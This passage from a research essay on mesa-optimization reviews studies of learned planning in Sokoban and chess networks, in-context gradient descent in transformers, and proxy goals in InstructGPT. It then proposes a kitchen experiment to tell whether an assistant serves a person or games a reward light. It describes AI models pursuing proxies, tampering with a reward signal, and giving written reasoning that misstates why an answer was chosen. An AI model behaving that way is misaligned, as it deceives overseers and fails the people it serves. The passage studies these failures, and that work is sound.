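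The team then edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction that led along the long route to the start of that route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Edited route | Success with the plan's directions | Success with random directions |
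|---|---|---|
| Agent's own path, final layer | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, final layer | 80.6% | 4.1% |
| Box's path, first layer | 56.2% | 31.5% |

Random edits often diverted the agent's own path, so the result for the box's path in the final layer is the clearest evidence that the network acts on its plan. The experiment follows the same logic as injecting a belief about a user's preferences into the flight-recommendation models, but it injects a route instead.

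Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of a similar network. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The network marks possible first moves next to each box and possible last moves next to each target.
2. Its weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
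4. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Clearing the stored values in the 59 channels that carry these routes caused a 57.6% drop in the solve rate, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. A 1.4-fold increase in the weights that extend routes let the network solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained on 10 × 10 boards.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimizers that act on goals exist. The network builds and discards plans, which satisfies the harder part of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Whether it explicitly represents an objective is more debatable. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, but the values along a route do not reflect its length. The network tends to take short routes because they connect to the target first, and the team could exploit this to make it take a longer one. Its preference for short routes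 therefore comes from how the search runs, and a researcher looking for a stored objective could miss it. The larger objective, getting boxes onto targets, matched the training reward, so the network is an example of learned search without a harmful proxy.

Chess networks can represent a plan and still choose a different move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, internally represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one, even without its external search. That work followed only one line of play, so it could not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network holds information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers several lines.

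Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the same network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output was different. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. The later layers favoured safer moves, and steering the network away from that preference recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The network's estimate of who would win also favoured the correct move in 97% of the puzzles.

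A reward inferrer could fail in the same way, by correctly inferring what someone wants but then defaulting to behavior that was usually safe in training. The oracle-tuned flight models showed a mild form of this failure when they chose worse flights than their decoded beliefs supported.

### Transformers that fit a model to their inputs

The word "mesa-optimizer" also appears in work on networks that only make predictions. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences generated by simple rules. In the basic case, each item is a fixed matrix times the previous one, and the matrix changes from sequence to sequence. Their hypothesis is that the transformer fits its own matrix Φ to the sequence so far by reducing the squared error

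L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{t+1} − Φ s_t‖²

They proved that one layer of simplified attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on this loss, changing Φ to Φ − η∇L(Φ), where η is the step size. In an example with single numbers instead of matrices, the sequence is 1, 2, 4, Φ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The slope of the loss is 5(Φ − 2), so the first three steps give Φ = 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the true value of 2. The prediction for the next item rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, approaching the correct answer of 8. For deeper networks, they gave a different construction, in which early layers transform the inputs so that a single step nearly reaches the minimum.

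In the theory, a layer can take this step only if it has each item paired with the one before it. The transformer received the items separately, so the theory predicts that it will learn to pair them. After training, probes could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output for the current one, so the network had learned to make the pairs. This supports the proposed mechanism, although other algorithms could also need such pairs.

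*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a more limited answer about when training leads to this solution. It proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform gradient descent on an internal loss if a particular condition holds. Otherwise, the trained network does not in general carry out ordinary gradient descent.

*Context Collapse* (2026) lists gradient descent and Bayesian inference as two theoretical accounts of how transformers learn from their inputs. Both can be true in simple regression. If the hidden weights and the noise are Gaussian, the posterior mean is the ridge regression solution, which Raventós and colleagues used as a benchmark. This solution minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights, so a network could reach the Bayesian answer by running an optimizer.

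Such an optimizer adjusts an internal model to fit data it has already received, but does not compare actions by what they would do to the world. For this reason, Taufeeque and colleagues say that regression inside a transformer isn't agentic behaviour. In the kitchen, a network might use gradient steps to estimate how much someone values caffeine, then choose a drink with a separate calculation. Finding the gradient steps would show how the network estimates θ, but not whether it serves the person or the light.

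According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers recovered the state of the board from the activations of a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they edited this internal board state, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The network used a representation of the board to predict moves, but its training did not reward winning.

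### Language models trained on human judgements

Developers did not build today's general-purpose chatbots to infer rewards, and their training does not usually sample a new hidden reward for each user. But it often uses people's ratings, which raises the question of whether a model learns what users want or what the raters reward.

OpenAI's InstructGPT shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has learned a proxy or its actual training signal. Its developers trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have learned the proxy "give an informative answer" because it trained mostly on innocent questions, where this led to the same replies as "be helpful without doing harm". Or it may have learned its training signal correctly, because the raters preferred the harmful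 answer under instructions that put helpfulness first during training. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, which leaves both explanations open.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle such questions either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. In one example, the model described a board with one O and six empty squares as having two Os and one empty square, but still chose the best move. In another, it wrote out a sensible plan of moves and countermoves while misdescribing the board. The paper interprets this as the model using features in the prompt rather than searching internally. Similarly, a chatbot that writes about what its user wants, or what a grader would reward, may be choosing its answer for other reasons.

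Evidence of planning from inside deployed models is more limited. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found some planning within a single line of text. This suggests that a model trained to predict text can plan more than one word ahead, but it provides little evidence about whose wishes its plans serve.

### A test that would combine these methods

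The Sokoban networks have plans that researchers can edit but no hidden reward to infer. The sphere-visiting agent has a hidden reward, but nobody compared its behaviour with an exact Bayesian solution or edited its beliefs. The flight-recommendation models have an exact solution and beliefs that researchers can edit, but their task has no proxy that diverges from the user's preferences. No study combines all of these features in a network that learned reward inference through ordinary meta-training.

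The kitchen is small enough for such an experiment. Designers could train an assistant on the shared reward, with a light that comes on whenever the assistant delivers the right drink. They could also compute the exact posterior and the best action after every history. They would first check that the network matches both on ordinary episodes, including rare histories. Three further tests would distinguish between the explanations.

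In the forced-choice tests, the designers put the preferred drink on one side of the kitchen and a switch for the light on the other. They vary the distances and the share of training kitchens that contain a switch, which ranges from none to 10%. A network that plans for the person should keep choosing the drink even when the switch is closer.

**Altered human models.** During training, the network also receives the person's reliability, which is the chance that they choose their preferred drink. With the kitchen's usual prior and penalties, and no option to wait for more choices, the best assistant stops asking and fetches coffee once coffee leads by one choice for someone who is 95% reliable, by two at 80% and by six at 60%. If the designers leave 60% out of training, a network that applies Bayes' rule should still switch to fetching at a lead of six, while one that stores a separate rule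 for each reliability it saw in training would have no rule for 60% and could switch at the wrong lead.

**Edited beliefs.** The designers use probes to find the network's estimate of which drink the person prefers and its prediction of which drink will turn on the light. They then edit only the prediction about the light. The network should switch drinks if it plans to turn on the light, but not if it plans to give the person the drink they prefer.

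The last test requires editing the network's representations of the light and the preference separately, which may be impossible if the two always coincide in training, because the network may represent them as one quantity. Adding kitchens where they differ would fix this, but rewarding the network in those kitchens would also teach it to ignore the light. One solution is to first train the network only to predict what the person will choose and whether the light will come on, in kitchens where faulty wiring sometimes makes the light and the preference differ. The reward stage could then use only kitchens where the two agree. The designers would have to check afterwards that the network still represents them separately, and repeat the procedure with many random seeds, since changing only the seed changed what the maze agents pursued.
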